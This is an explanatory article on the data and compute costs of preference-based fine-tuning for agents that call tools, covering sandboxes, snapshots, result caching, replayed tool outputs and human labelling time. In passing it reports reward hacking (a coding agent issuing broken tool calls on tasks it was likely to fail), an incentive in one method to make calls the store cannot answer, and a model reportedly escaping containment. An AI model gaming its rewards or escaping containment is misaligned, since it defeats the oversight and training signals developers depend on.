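# The data and compute cost of preference-based fine-tuning for agents that execute code or call external APIs

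## What preference-based training of an agent involves

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two behaviours is better. It normally follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good examples. Developers adopted the method for chat, where a behaviour is one piece of text.

Developers now also apply preference-based training to agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing tool calls, which are instructions that outside software executes, such as a shell command or a request to a payment service. The behaviour to be judged is a long sequence of calls, some of which change files, databases or accounts. This adds to the cost of training because each attempt needs its own copy of whatever the agent acts on, each judgement takes longer, and one verdict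 has to cover many actions.

### The four steps for chat

Preference-based training usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT.

First, a model already trained to imitate human answers to about 13,000 prompts generates several responses to a single prompt.

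People then compare the responses. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking is converted into preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so this method produces many labels with little extra work, although many pairs from the same ranking share a response. The comparison data covered 33,000 prompts, and labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

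Next comes the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the popular one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the reward model scores reply A at 2.0 and reply B at 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will prefer A in 82% of comparisons. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller picks A and 1.70 if the labeller picks B, and the higher loss produces a much larger correction. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%. Ouyang and colleagues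 therefore shifted their scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

Last, the developers optimise the policy, which is the model under training viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. The policy answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People label nothing at this stage. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is a coefficient β times the distance between the policy and the model it started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

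An InstructGPT episode consists of one prompt and one response. It ends once the response receives a reward, and nothing outside the text changes. Generating a thousand responses takes a lot of computing, but only the models need to run.

### The agent loop

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a tool call as

Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

An agent's environment is the software, data and tools it acts on, together with the rules for how actions change them. When the agent calls tool d with arguments u while the environment is in state s, the tool returns feedback f and leaves the environment in state s′. A chat response does not act on an environment, so it has no equivalent of s′.

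For example, a customer writes to an online shop's customer-service agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. In its first turn, the agent calls `lookup_order` with the order number, and the shop's database returns the item, the price, the delivery date and the card used. The agent compares these with the refund policy in its instructions. In the next turn, it calls `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, and the payment service returns a confirmation. It then calls `send_email` with a message about the refund, and the mail server returns a confirmation that it has accepted the message. The agent writes a closing line, which ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task). The written record of an episode is called its trajectory.

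According to Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, a model calls a tool by writing the call as text and closing it with a marker. Generation then stops while software runs the call and adds the result to the model's text, after which generation resumes. During training, developers mask these results so that the model learns from its own output rather than learning to predict what a tool will return.

The calls in the refund case differ in what they leave behind:

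| Tool call | Effect outside the text | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | None; it only reads | Nothing to undo |
| `issue_refund` | Changes the order record and moves money | The record, yes; the payment, only briefly and not by the agent |
| `send_email` | Puts a message in the customer's inbox | No |

A second database write restores the order record, but undoing the refund depends on the payment company's rules. If the shop uses Stripe, its staff have a very short window to cancel a card refund, and they must do it by hand in the web dashboard, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*. After that, the shop has to charge the customer again. Software can cancel only refunds that still await some action from the customer, according to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, so an agent that refunds the wrong card payment cannot itself cancel the refund.

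The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets tool builders label these differences by marking a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside systems. A tool without labels counts as the worst case on all four. `issue_refund` is not safe to repeat unless the shop blocks double payments, and `send_email` reaches outside systems. The labels are only hints, and a builder can mislabel a tool by mistake or on purpose.

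Developers run training episodes in a sandbox so that a half-trained model cannot send real refunds. The sandbox is an isolated computer that holds a copy of the shop and can be reset afterwards. Wolfe points out that each episode needs its own sandbox, because several attempts at the same task would otherwise edit the same records.

### What counts as a preference in 2026

The simplest way to collect preference data for an agent is the same as for a chat model. A person reads two trajectories of the kettle case and picks the better one. By 2026, the term "preference-based" also covers data sources that involve no paid human comparison.

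A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare trajectories, often using a list of written criteria (a rubric). In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used judges for web-design tasks, with a checklist of about 26 items per task covering areas such as function, content and layout. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. However, on 15,698 individual head-to-head comparisons, they matched the human verdict only 34% to 41% of the time. This poor agreement is the more relevant result because preference training uses individual verdicts.

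User behaviour is another source of preference data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor deploys a version of its coding agent to customers, turns their reactions into rewards, and ships an updated version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits survived in the customer's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures are close to what the training rewards, so they show that the optimisation worked but not how much better the software became.

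User feedback is also unbalanced. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior engineers at work and had a judge label the user's reaction to each reply. About 77% of reactions were neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive, because satisfied users move on to the next request. These labels apply to single replies, so training on them requires a loss function that does not need pairs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced the same scarcity of feedback in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained their scoring model mostly on 24 behavioural features observable in the trajectory and added real outcomes where they existed.

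Most published agent training uses verifiable rewards instead of preferences. These are scores that a program computes, for example by running a unit test or checking the final database state. The Qwen Team put the share at "the vast majority". Verifiable rewards are attractive because, once someone has written the test, scoring another attempt costs almost nothing and does not depend on taste.

The kettle case shows that a test catches only some faults. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) test agents on very similar work, giving a retail agent seven tools that write to the database and eight that do not. An episode scores 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required facts, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can score 1 while breaking shop policy, for example by issuing a return that the customer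 never confirmed. An agent that was curt in its email would also pass. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that some of the original tasks are faulty because no agent can solve them or because they have more than one right answer.

Preferences capture qualities that pass-or-fail tests miss. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, quote a researcher as saying that many coding solutions pass the unit tests but some are "nicer" in their engineering trade-offs. In customer service, the tests miss tone and restraint before an irreversible action. *RUBAS* (2026) applies written criteria to agent safety for this reason. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, treats rubrics as a complement to pass-or-fail rewards even where a correct answer exists.

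### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms recur in this work. They differ mainly in whether they need fresh episodes and how many models they keep in memory.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) runs the current policy, scores the results and updates the policy, limiting how much it changes at each step. A second network, called the value model or critic, predicts the score at each point. The difference between the actual and predicted scores, called the advantage, determines the direction and size of the update.

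Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. It runs a group of episodes of the same task and scores each against the others, so a task provides no training signal if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Wolfe calls GRPO the most common choice for agents, but adds that the developers of the GLM-5.2 model went back to PPO because very long episodes broke into uneven numbers of pieces, which made group comparison awkward.

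Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on stored preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and needs neither a separate reward model nor new episodes during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to code and steadier to train than RLHF. The original experiments by Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, where producing a response takes little compute. For an agent, creating the preference pairs still requires running episodes.

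*A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "preference" only for the DPO family and classifies PPO as a reward-function method. A broader definition is more convenient for counting costs, because PPO and GRPO can both take their rewards from a model or judge that stands in for human preference.

### The parts of the bill

The cost of a training run breaks down as follows:

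```
Total cost = pairs × (two episodes + one label)
           + reward-model training
           + rounds × tasks × episodes per task
                    × (tokens + environment + scoring)
           + model updates
           + monitoring
```

- The first line is the preference data. For each pair, the developer runs the agent twice on the same task and pays a person or a judge to choose.
- Reward-model training is the computing that fits the scoring model to those pairs.
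- Rounds × tasks × episodes per task counts the rollouts, which are the episodes that the current policy produces for training. A round is one cycle of rollouts followed by an update.
- Tokens stands for the computing that generates the agent's text and reads the tool results.
- Environment stands for starting, running and resetting the sandbox, plus a share of what the task cost to build, typically $200 to $2,000 according to the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed.
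- Scoring is the work of running the reward model, judge or test on a finished episode.
- Model updates are the computing that changes the policy's weights.
- Monitoring pays for catching reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Cursor's agent, for instance, learned to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system threw such cases away, as Jackson and colleagues report.

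Few projects incur all of these costs. A verifiable reward removes the need for preference pairs and a reward model, but requires writing and running a test. Training with DPO on a fixed set of pairs requires no reward model or rollouts. Ranking reduces the number of episodes to generate, since nine ranked episodes give 36 pairs, which would take 72 episodes if each pair were collected separately. However, someone has to read all nine trajectories to rank them. Chat training spends almost nothing on the environment.

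In the rollout line, small settings multiply into large numbers. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a run with a batch of 64 tasks and eight rollouts per task, or 512 responses for a single update. Each response is a short suggested edit scored by a pass-or-fail check. An agent trained with the same settings would need 512 sandboxes. One team that Wolfe quotes started 512 containers, a common type of sandbox, in parallel in each round, and the load crashed the software managing them.

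## Why actions with side effects make every attempt cost more

Comparing two attempts at a task is fair only if both start from the same state. For a chat model, that means sending the same prompt twice. An agent's first attempt changes the files, database records and running programs that a second attempt would start from, so each attempt needs its own copy of them.

### Two episodes on one database

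Suppose a developer runs the kettle case twice, as episodes A and B, on a single copy of the shop's database. In episode A, the agent looks up the order and issues the refund. When the agent in episode B then calls `lookup_order`, the record already shows a refund. Episode B is now a different task, because the customer is asking for something that has already happened. If the agent in B does nothing, a check of the final database finds A's correct refund and gives B full marks. If B's lookup had come before A's refund, both agents would have issued refunds and both episodes would have failed the check.

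Human labels go wrong for the same reason. In the Bradley-Terry model, the effect of the starting state cancels out only when both episodes start from the same state. If the agent behaves equally well in episodes A and B but the altered record lowers B's score by 1.5, labellers will prefer A 82% of the time, and the reward model will learn from a difference unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

Group methods turn the same fault into a training update. In GRPO, an episode's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four episodes sharing a database might all look up the order before any refund lands, then each issue one correct refund just before finishing. A test run at the end of each episode scores the first 1 and the other three 0, because the database holds extra refunds by the time they finish. The average is 0.25 and the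 standard deviation 0.43, so the first episode gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training then favours the wording of whichever episode finished first. With private copies of the database, all four would score 1 and the update would be zero, which is right because they behaved identically.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent on a text-only task can go back a step by deleting the end of its prompt, whereas a coding agent's commands, such as deleting files or installing packages, have lasting effects on the disk. Undoing those commands requires resetting files and memory together, because a program that is still running may hold the contents of a file that no longer exists.

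### The life of a sandbox

For the kettle case, one sandbox goes through six steps:

1. **Create.** Software starts the sandbox, usually as a container or a small virtual machine. *Planarian* (2026), which describes software for managing agent sandboxes, treats the container as the boundary of the agent's local state. A snapshot can restore what is inside that boundary but cannot recall an email that has left it.
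2. **Load data.** The sandbox receives the customer, the order, the shop's refund policy, and stand-ins for the payment service and mail server.
3. **Run.** The agent works through its turns, and the sandbox stays in memory while the model writes each one.
4. **Save the final state.** The training system records the database and any changed files.
5. **Score.** A test or judge examines the result. Tests can leave files of their own, so Dong and colleagues save the sandbox before a test and restore it afterwards.
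6. **Destroy.** The system deletes the sandbox and frees its memory and disk space.

A chat response needs only the scoring step, while an agent needs all six steps for every rollout. In a small experiment in *TVCACHE*, Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks in batches of four tasks with eight rollouts each. Each update needed 32 containers, and their system started the next 32 while the current ones ran. At a much larger scale, DeepSeek's training platform hosts more than 380,000 sandboxes at once, according to Dong and colleagues.

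Creating sandboxes can also leave expensive processors idle. When training waits for the sandboxes to start, the share of time in which the processors do useful work is

busy share = (generation + update) / (sandbox creation + generation + update)

Dong and colleagues measured these times separately and put them into the formula. With their own system, DeltaBox, the processors would be busy 95–97% of the time, compared with 66–67% for E2B and 47–57% for CubeSandbox, two existing sandbox platforms.

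Those gaps are large mainly because the training steps were short. The paper's figures for 64 rollouts imply that generation and the update together took about eight seconds, while creating the sandboxes took just under four seconds with E2B and about nine with CubeSandbox. If generation had taken five minutes, as in a more realistic coding task, E2B's four seconds would have left the processors idle only about 1% of the time.

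Long episodes shift spending toward memory. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of about 185 MB for the software that supports one agent, with bursts above 4 GB when a tool runs. A machine hosting 100 sandboxes therefore needs about 18 GB before any tool runs, and ten simultaneous bursts add another 40 GB. The operator has to pay for that spare capacity even though most sandboxes are waiting for the model at any moment.

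### What environments cost to build

Before a system can copy the shop, someone has to build it. Barber and Denain collected prices from their 18 interviewees and added one published estimate:

| Item | Typical price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One task with its scoring method | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
| An especially complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Interviewees |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | The research firm SemiAnalysis |
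| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the shared price | Two suppliers, independently |

The task range is the firmest of these figures and the $300,000 the weakest.

What matters for a training budget is how many episodes share the price:

build cost per episode = (environment price / number of tasks + task price) / episodes per task

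Suppose a shop replica costs $20,000 and supports 200 tasks that cost $500 each. The replica adds $100 per task, bringing the total to $600. If the agent attempts each task eight times in each of ten passes through the data, the build cost is $7.50 per attempt. Buying the replica and tasks exclusively, at 4.5 times the price, raises that to about $34.

One interviewee suggested limiting reuse by discarding a task once the agent solves it about 70% of the time, since the agent learns little from easy tasks. If that happens after 16 attempts, the $7.50 becomes $37.50. Coding environments also spread their costs over fewer tasks, commonly just one, whereas a website replica can support hundreds. However, setting up a code repository is relatively cheap.

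Cheap training tasks can cost more than they save. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to quickly build buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. The company Mechanize estimates that each task uses about $2,400 of compute in training, more than most tasks cost to write, so a bad task wastes that compute as well as its purchase price.

Environments are still a minority expense. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Barber and Denain compare that with a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The difference in the two companies' sizes is not enough to explain the gap.

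### Saving and copying a sandbox

The least drastic way to save money is to keep the real environment but stop rebuilding it for every attempt. A snapshot saves a sandbox's state so that software can restore it later. A fork starts several sandboxes from one snapshot, and each copy stores only what it changes.

Dong and colleagues compared six ways to save and restore a coding agent's files and running programs. These are the average times per operation:

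| Method | Save (ms) | Restore (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat every earlier command | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker virtual machine, saving changes only | 648 | 2,568 |
| Copy the files and save program memory | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 11 | 1.9 |

DeltaBox is faster because it stores only what changes from one turn to the next. On average, a step altered just 12.2% of program memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox also saves these changes while the model is writing its next turn, so the agent does not wait. Creating as many as 64 copies from one prepared sandbox took between 0.55 and 5.1 milliseconds per copy.

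The benefit depends on the training method. Dong and colleagues took these timings on a search procedure that returns to earlier states about 28 times per task. Ordinary GRPO needs one clean copy at the start of each episode and never returns to an earlier state, so the main saving is in preparation. In the slowest method, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took about 6.4 of the 14.2 seconds. Across 512 rollouts, that adds up to about 55 minutes of machine time per update, although the sandboxes can do this work in parallel. Methods that branch from the middle of an episode, for instance to estimate the value of a turn, gain much more. DeepSeek's platform does not roll back running sandboxes, so very large training systems can evidently manage without rollback.

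Saving a sandbox after every turn can slow tasks down, because many sandboxes share one disk. Wu and colleagues found that saving everything every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on a machine. Their system, Crab, checks what each turn changed and then saves the files, the running programs, both or neither. More than 75% of turns left nothing worth saving. Crab cut snapshot traffic by up to 87%, and tasks that crashed once finished within 1.9% of the time of an undisturbed run.

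Those results concern recovery from crashes and don't measure savings in training. The finding that most turns change nothing should still apply to training, because it describes how agents behave, but it is hard to use without monitoring the operating system. A shop can label `lookup_order` as read-only, but 60% of the tool calls in Wu and colleagues' command-line data were general shell commands. A call that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints a line or deletes a folder.

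Partial snapshots take fewer resources, but they often leave agents unable to finish their tasks after a crash. When Wu and colleagues restored only the conversation, agents completed 8–13% of the command-line tasks. Restoring the files as well raised that to 28–42%, and Crab reached 100% by also restoring running programs where they mattered.

A snapshot restores only the state inside the sandbox. If a developer restores the kettle case to the moment before the refund, the agent will call `issue_refund` again, and a real payment service may issue the refund twice. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a remedy from earlier work on restoring agents, which is to record irreversible tool effects and check that record when restoring the agent. For training, a stand-in payment service inside the sandbox is simpler, but somebody has to build it.

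### Reusing results that tools have already returned

Attempts at the same task often begin in the same way. Eight coding episodes, for example, may all download the same project and run the same tests. Kumar and colleagues show why a cache that matches only on the command can't reliably avoid this repeated work. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again with the same command, the cache returns the old contents the second time.

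Their system, TVCache, checks the whole call history instead. It stores each task's past call sequences in a tree and reuses a result only if every earlier call in the episode matches a path in that tree. In the kettle case, a `lookup_order` call before the refund and one after it are at different points on the path, so they never share a result. When only the first part of the history matches, TVCache can continue from a saved copy of the sandbox at that point, if it has one. It saves a copy only when repeating the call would take longer than saving and restoring the sandbox.

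Kumar and colleagues report reuse rates of up to 70%, but the averages over training were lower:

| Type of task | Share of episode time spent on tools | Average share of calls reused |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 43% | 14–25% |
| Database queries | 7% | 33% |
| Video questions | 12% | 64% |

Rewards during training followed almost the same curves with and without the store, so the saving had no visible cost in quality.

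On the harder command-line tasks, the smaller model's median time per call fell from 18.7 to 2.7 seconds with TVCache, a factor of 6.9, although TVCache reused answers for only 14% of calls. Reusing that few answers is unlikely to lower the median so much, so much of the gain probably comes from the sandboxes that TVCache prepares in advance.

For database queries, Kumar and colleagues give an expected speed-up of 2.9 times, which is too high. A reused answer took 6.5 milliseconds and a fresh one took 56.6. If 33% of calls are reused, the average is about 40 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Since tools took up only 7% of the episode, this shortens the whole episode by about 2%. Reuse helped more on the video tasks, where some tools call OpenAI's paid service, and it cut the number of tokens bought by a factor of three.

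Matching the full history guarantees a correct answer only if the same calls always produce the same result. A copy of a shop database meets that condition, but a live website or a tool that reads the clock does not.

### Replaying stored results

TVCache runs the real tool whenever its cache has no match. In *CacheRL*, Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) never run a tool during training. They collected 40,850 results for 1,185 tools from existing trajectories and replayed them to train a 4-billion-parameter model. They estimate that this cuts the cost of a rollout from dollars to fractions of a cent.

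An agent in training makes calls that nobody has recorded. CacheRL first looks for a recorded call to the same tool with the same arguments. If that fails, it returns the result of a similar call or, if nothing is similar, any stored result for that tool. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks for the weather in San Francisco and receives the weather in San Jose. In the kettle case, the agent might receive someone else's order and refund the wrong amount. Stored results also don't reflect earlier calls, so a second `lookup_order` after the refund would return the pre-refund record.

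About 50% of results were exact, 17% came from similar calls and 33% were fallbacks. Islam and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of rollouts in one place and shares of tool calls in another. The difference matters because the agent made about 4.5 calls per rollout. If each call independently has a 50% chance of an exact match, only about 4% of rollouts contain nothing but exact results.

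To avoid punishing the agent for bad data, CacheRL changes the scoring according to the worst match in the rollout:

reward = α × answer score + (1 − α) × process score

The answer score comes from a judge that compares the final answer with a reference. The process score comes from a program that checks form, such as whether the tool names are valid. The weight α is 0.6 when all results are exact, 0.3 when the worst is a similar call, and 0.1 when the worst is a fallback.

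Removing this adjustment lowered the score on held-out tasks from 0.779 to 0.645. However, under GRPO, the adjustment can also reward an agent for making calls that the store cannot answer. Process scores averaged 0.94 and answer scores 0.34, so shifting weight towards process raises the reward. The average reward was 0.63 for rollouts with exact results, 0.73 for those with similar results and 0.81 for those with fallbacks. Training remained stable despite this unwanted incentive.

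Supervised training alone reached 0.756, and reinforcement learning added only 0.023, which suggests that inexact replay prevented most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Islam and colleagues attribute this limit to the quality of the stored results and consider live tool execution the most valuable next step.

### Generating environments and imitating tools

A developer can also have language models write the environment. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to search the web for documentation of real services, a second to write a database and working code for the tools, and a third to test them and send back error reports. The loop ends when the tests pass or the revision limit is reached. The result is ordinary software, so a refund changes a record and a later lookup shows the change. Each session can load a saved starting state, so every episode gets the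 private copy it needs.

The system produced 85 environments with 842 tools. Training on them raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real tool servers, from 5.2% to 13.8%. That is a large relative gain, but the agent still failed about six tasks in seven.

Results on τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, depended heavily on which domains the generated environments covered. The environments included travel but not telecoms, and the same model improved from 32% to 44% on airline tasks but fell from 22% to 13% on telecoms tasks. Neither change is visible in the overall benchmark score, which rose by just over one point.

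Scoring was still difficult when environments were written automatically, because several sequences of calls can be correct and the final database misses part of what a good agent does. Xu and colleagues got their best results by giving equal weight to a score for the final state and a score for similarity to a reference trajectory. Either score alone worked less well.

Another option is to have a language model write what a tool would have returned, instead of running the software. According to Kumar and colleagues, the developers of the Kimi K2 model did this to reduce the cost of tool calls. It takes little preparation because a description of the tool can replace a working copy. The weakness is that nothing outside the model's text keeps its outputs consistent. For example, a model simulating the shop's database may confirm a refund and later return a result that ignores it. Xu and colleagues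 criticise such simulators for inventing results and for being expensive and unstable themselves.

Imitating a tool can be slower than running it, because the simulator generates each result token by token. At five milliseconds per token, a 100-token reply takes half a second, while the real database query in Kumar and colleagues' experiment took 57 milliseconds. A simulator makes economic sense when the real tool is slow, charges for each call, as paid search does, or causes harm if the agent misuses it, as a payment service can. If a developer can copy the database, running the copy is faster and more accurate than simulating it.

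### When the saving turns into errors

Simulation clearly removes some costs, including fees for live services and the risk of sending real refunds. Whether it makes training cheaper depends on how many episodes remain faithful to the real tools. A rough measure is

cost per faithful episode = (model computing + environment) / share of episodes that are faithful

Suppose a live episode costs $1.50, with $0.50 for the model's computing and $1.00 for the tools. Replaying stored results reduces the tool cost to $0.01, so a replayed episode costs $0.51. If half the replayed episodes are faithful, each faithful one costs $1.02, which is still cheaper than a live episode. If only 4.4% are faithful, as in the pessimistic reading of CacheRL's figures, each faithful one costs more than $11. Replay breaks even when about a third of the episodes are faithful.

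This calculation may understate the harm of a spoiled episode. It counts the episode as useless, but training still updates the model on it, and the update may reward the wrong behaviour. An inexact result need not ruin an episode, though. An agent that receives San Jose's weather can still practise choosing a tool and reading its output.

The methods therefore suit different jobs. Snapshots and history-matched stores keep the real tool's behaviour and save time, but they don't reduce the work of building an environment. Generated environments reduce that work but introduce mistakes, which a developer can find by inspecting and testing the code. Loose replay and imitation take the least work to set up, but their mistakes are the hardest to detect because a wrong result can look plausible. For the kettle case, a small database with a stand-in payment service is easy to build and check, so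 there is little reason to accept the errors of replay.

### The price of containment

A sandbox also has to contain the agent, which has become a separate budget item for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run the model rather than update it). If generating the rollouts costs $100,000, monitoring them adds about $20,000.

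The percentage is an average, and OpenAI notes that it varies substantially between workloads. It applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. Smaller developers training weaker agents may have much less overhead. For a frontier developer, though, the overhead grows with every token the agent writes, so longer episodes increase it.

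Delays are the other expense. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it published the figures on 18 August 2026, its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of workloads for its Astra models were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI paused training again in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

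Anthropic had similar interruptions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time it was published, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or updated safeguards. In April, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its production training environments for roughly a month while staff repaired faulty ones and rebuilt the software around them. A company-wide security effort that spring, not limited to training, took about 150 product engineers off their usual work.

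Neither company gave a cost for its pauses. The direct cost depends on how much of the reserved hardware other projects can use during a pause, and the indirect cost depends on how much delaying the release matters to the business. A budget that only multiplies the number of episodes by a price per episode omits both costs.

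## What preference data costs when people must judge whole episodes

Once two episodes of the same task have finished, someone has to say which is better. If people do this, the cost is

labelling cost = number of pairs × minutes per pair × pay per minute

Each pair takes longer to label when the preferences are for agents, because the labeller reads two records of tool calls instead of two short replies. The number of pairs needed depends on how complicated the preference is and how close the developer wants to get to the best possible policy.

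### How long people take to read a trajectory

Reading speed gives a rough estimate of what a chat comparison costs. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) assumes an average of 238 words per minute when simulating users reading an assistant's messages. At that speed, a labeller needs about 1.7 minutes to read two 200-word replies, or about two minutes with a little time to decide. At $20 an hour, each comparison costs about 67 cents. A labeller who has to check facts will take longer.

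Several research teams have published how long their annotators spent on agent trajectories. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators with software engineering experience mark the errors in 148 trajectories. The tasks came from GAIA, which contains questions that require web research, and SWE-Bench Lite, which contains real software bugs. The annotators went through every model call and tool call in order, recorded each error's location, type, evidence and severity, and then rated the whole trajectory on qualities such as security and planning. This took 30 minutes for a GAIA trajectory and 40 minutes for a SWE-Bench one. Four rounds of checks at 20 minutes each brought the totals to about 110 and 120 person-minutes per trajectory.

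The checks took most of that time, but reviewers changed only 5% to 6% of the steps in the 63 trajectories for which Deshpande and colleagues report revisions. A developer buying training data might reasonably pay for one check instead of four. SWE-Bench trajectories took only a third more time to annotate than GAIA trajectories, even though they averaged 33 steps and GAIA trajectories averaged eight.

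*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the annotation time for another dataset, Who&When, in which three experts agreed on which agent and which step had caused each failure. The experts spent 84.3 person-hours on 184 trajectories. The paper describes this as 27.5 minutes per trajectory "per annotator", but 84.3 hours divided by 184 is 27.5 minutes for all three experts together, or an average of about nine minutes each, including discussions. The paper's price of $9.20 per trajectory, at $20 an hour, also matches the combined time.

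Annotators can work faster if a model has already looked for errors. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had language models flag suspicious steps and asked three professional data scientists whether each flag was right. The work took about 20 minutes per trajectory on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and 30 minutes on data-science coding tasks. To reduce the workload, the researchers showed annotators only trajectories with at least one flag and did not ask them to search for errors that the models had missed. They acknowledge that this design measures whether flags are correct better than whether the models find every error.

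The annotation task closest to a simple verdict is in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Annotators judged whether agents operating computers and phones had completed their tasks, in trajectories of up to 100 steps. Three people independently read each of 1,128 trajectories, including every screenshot, and wrote their reasons. Senior reviewers settled disagreements and later rechecked the hard cases. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 person-minutes per trajectory. That is about 14 minutes per reader, a slight overestimate because the total includes the senior reviewers' time.

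| Source | What people did | Person-minutes per trajectory | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Described every error, then checked four times | 110–120 | $37–40 |
| Sun and colleagues | Gave three verdicts on success, then reviewed | 43 | $14 |
| Ma and colleagues, on Who&When | Agreed on the cause of a failure | 27.5 | $9 |
| Pisupati and colleagues, coding | Checked errors that a model had flagged | 30 | $10 |
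| Pisupati and colleagues, customer service | Checked errors that a model had flagged | 20 | $7 |

### The price of 10,000 pairs

None of these annotators chose between two trajectories, so only part of each figure applies to preference data. Preference labellers still have to read both trajectories, because they cannot compare two refunds without knowing what each agent did, but they do not have to describe and classify every error. They should also get through the second trajectory faster than the first, since they already know the task and the shop's policy. But they may have to weigh one fault against another, which they would not have to do if they were only judging success. If one agent issues the refund without confirming it and the other confirms it but emails the customer twice, the labeller has to decide which fault is worse.

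Twenty minutes per trajectory is a reasonable middle assumption. For 10,000 pairs, with one labeller reading both trajectories in each pair, the cost is:

| Reading time | Hours | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, 2 minutes per pair | 333 | $6,700 |
| Agent, 14 minutes per trajectory | 4,667 | $93,000 |
| Agent, 20 minutes per trajectory | 6,667 | $133,000 |
| Agent, 115 minutes per trajectory | 38,333 | $767,000 |

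The price in the last row covers far more detail than a preference requires. It is closer to the cost of annotating every error and checking the annotations to a research standard.

The hourly rate and the number of readers per pair affect these figures just as much. The annotators in the study by Pisupati and colleagues each had more than ten years' experience, and people with that much experience rarely work for $20 an hour. At $100 an hour, the middle estimate rises to $667,000. The three annotators in the study by Sun and colleagues agreed unanimously on only 75% of trajectories, so a single reader would have produced a fair number of disputed labels. Using three readers for every pair would triple the cost.

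Ranking lowers the cost. If a labeller reads and ranks four trajectories of one task, 80 minutes of reading yields six pairs, or about 13 minutes per pair instead of 40. Ten thousand pairs then cost about $44,000. The actual saving is smaller than these figures suggest because the pairs share trajectories, and because remembering four long trajectories well enough to rank them takes extra time.

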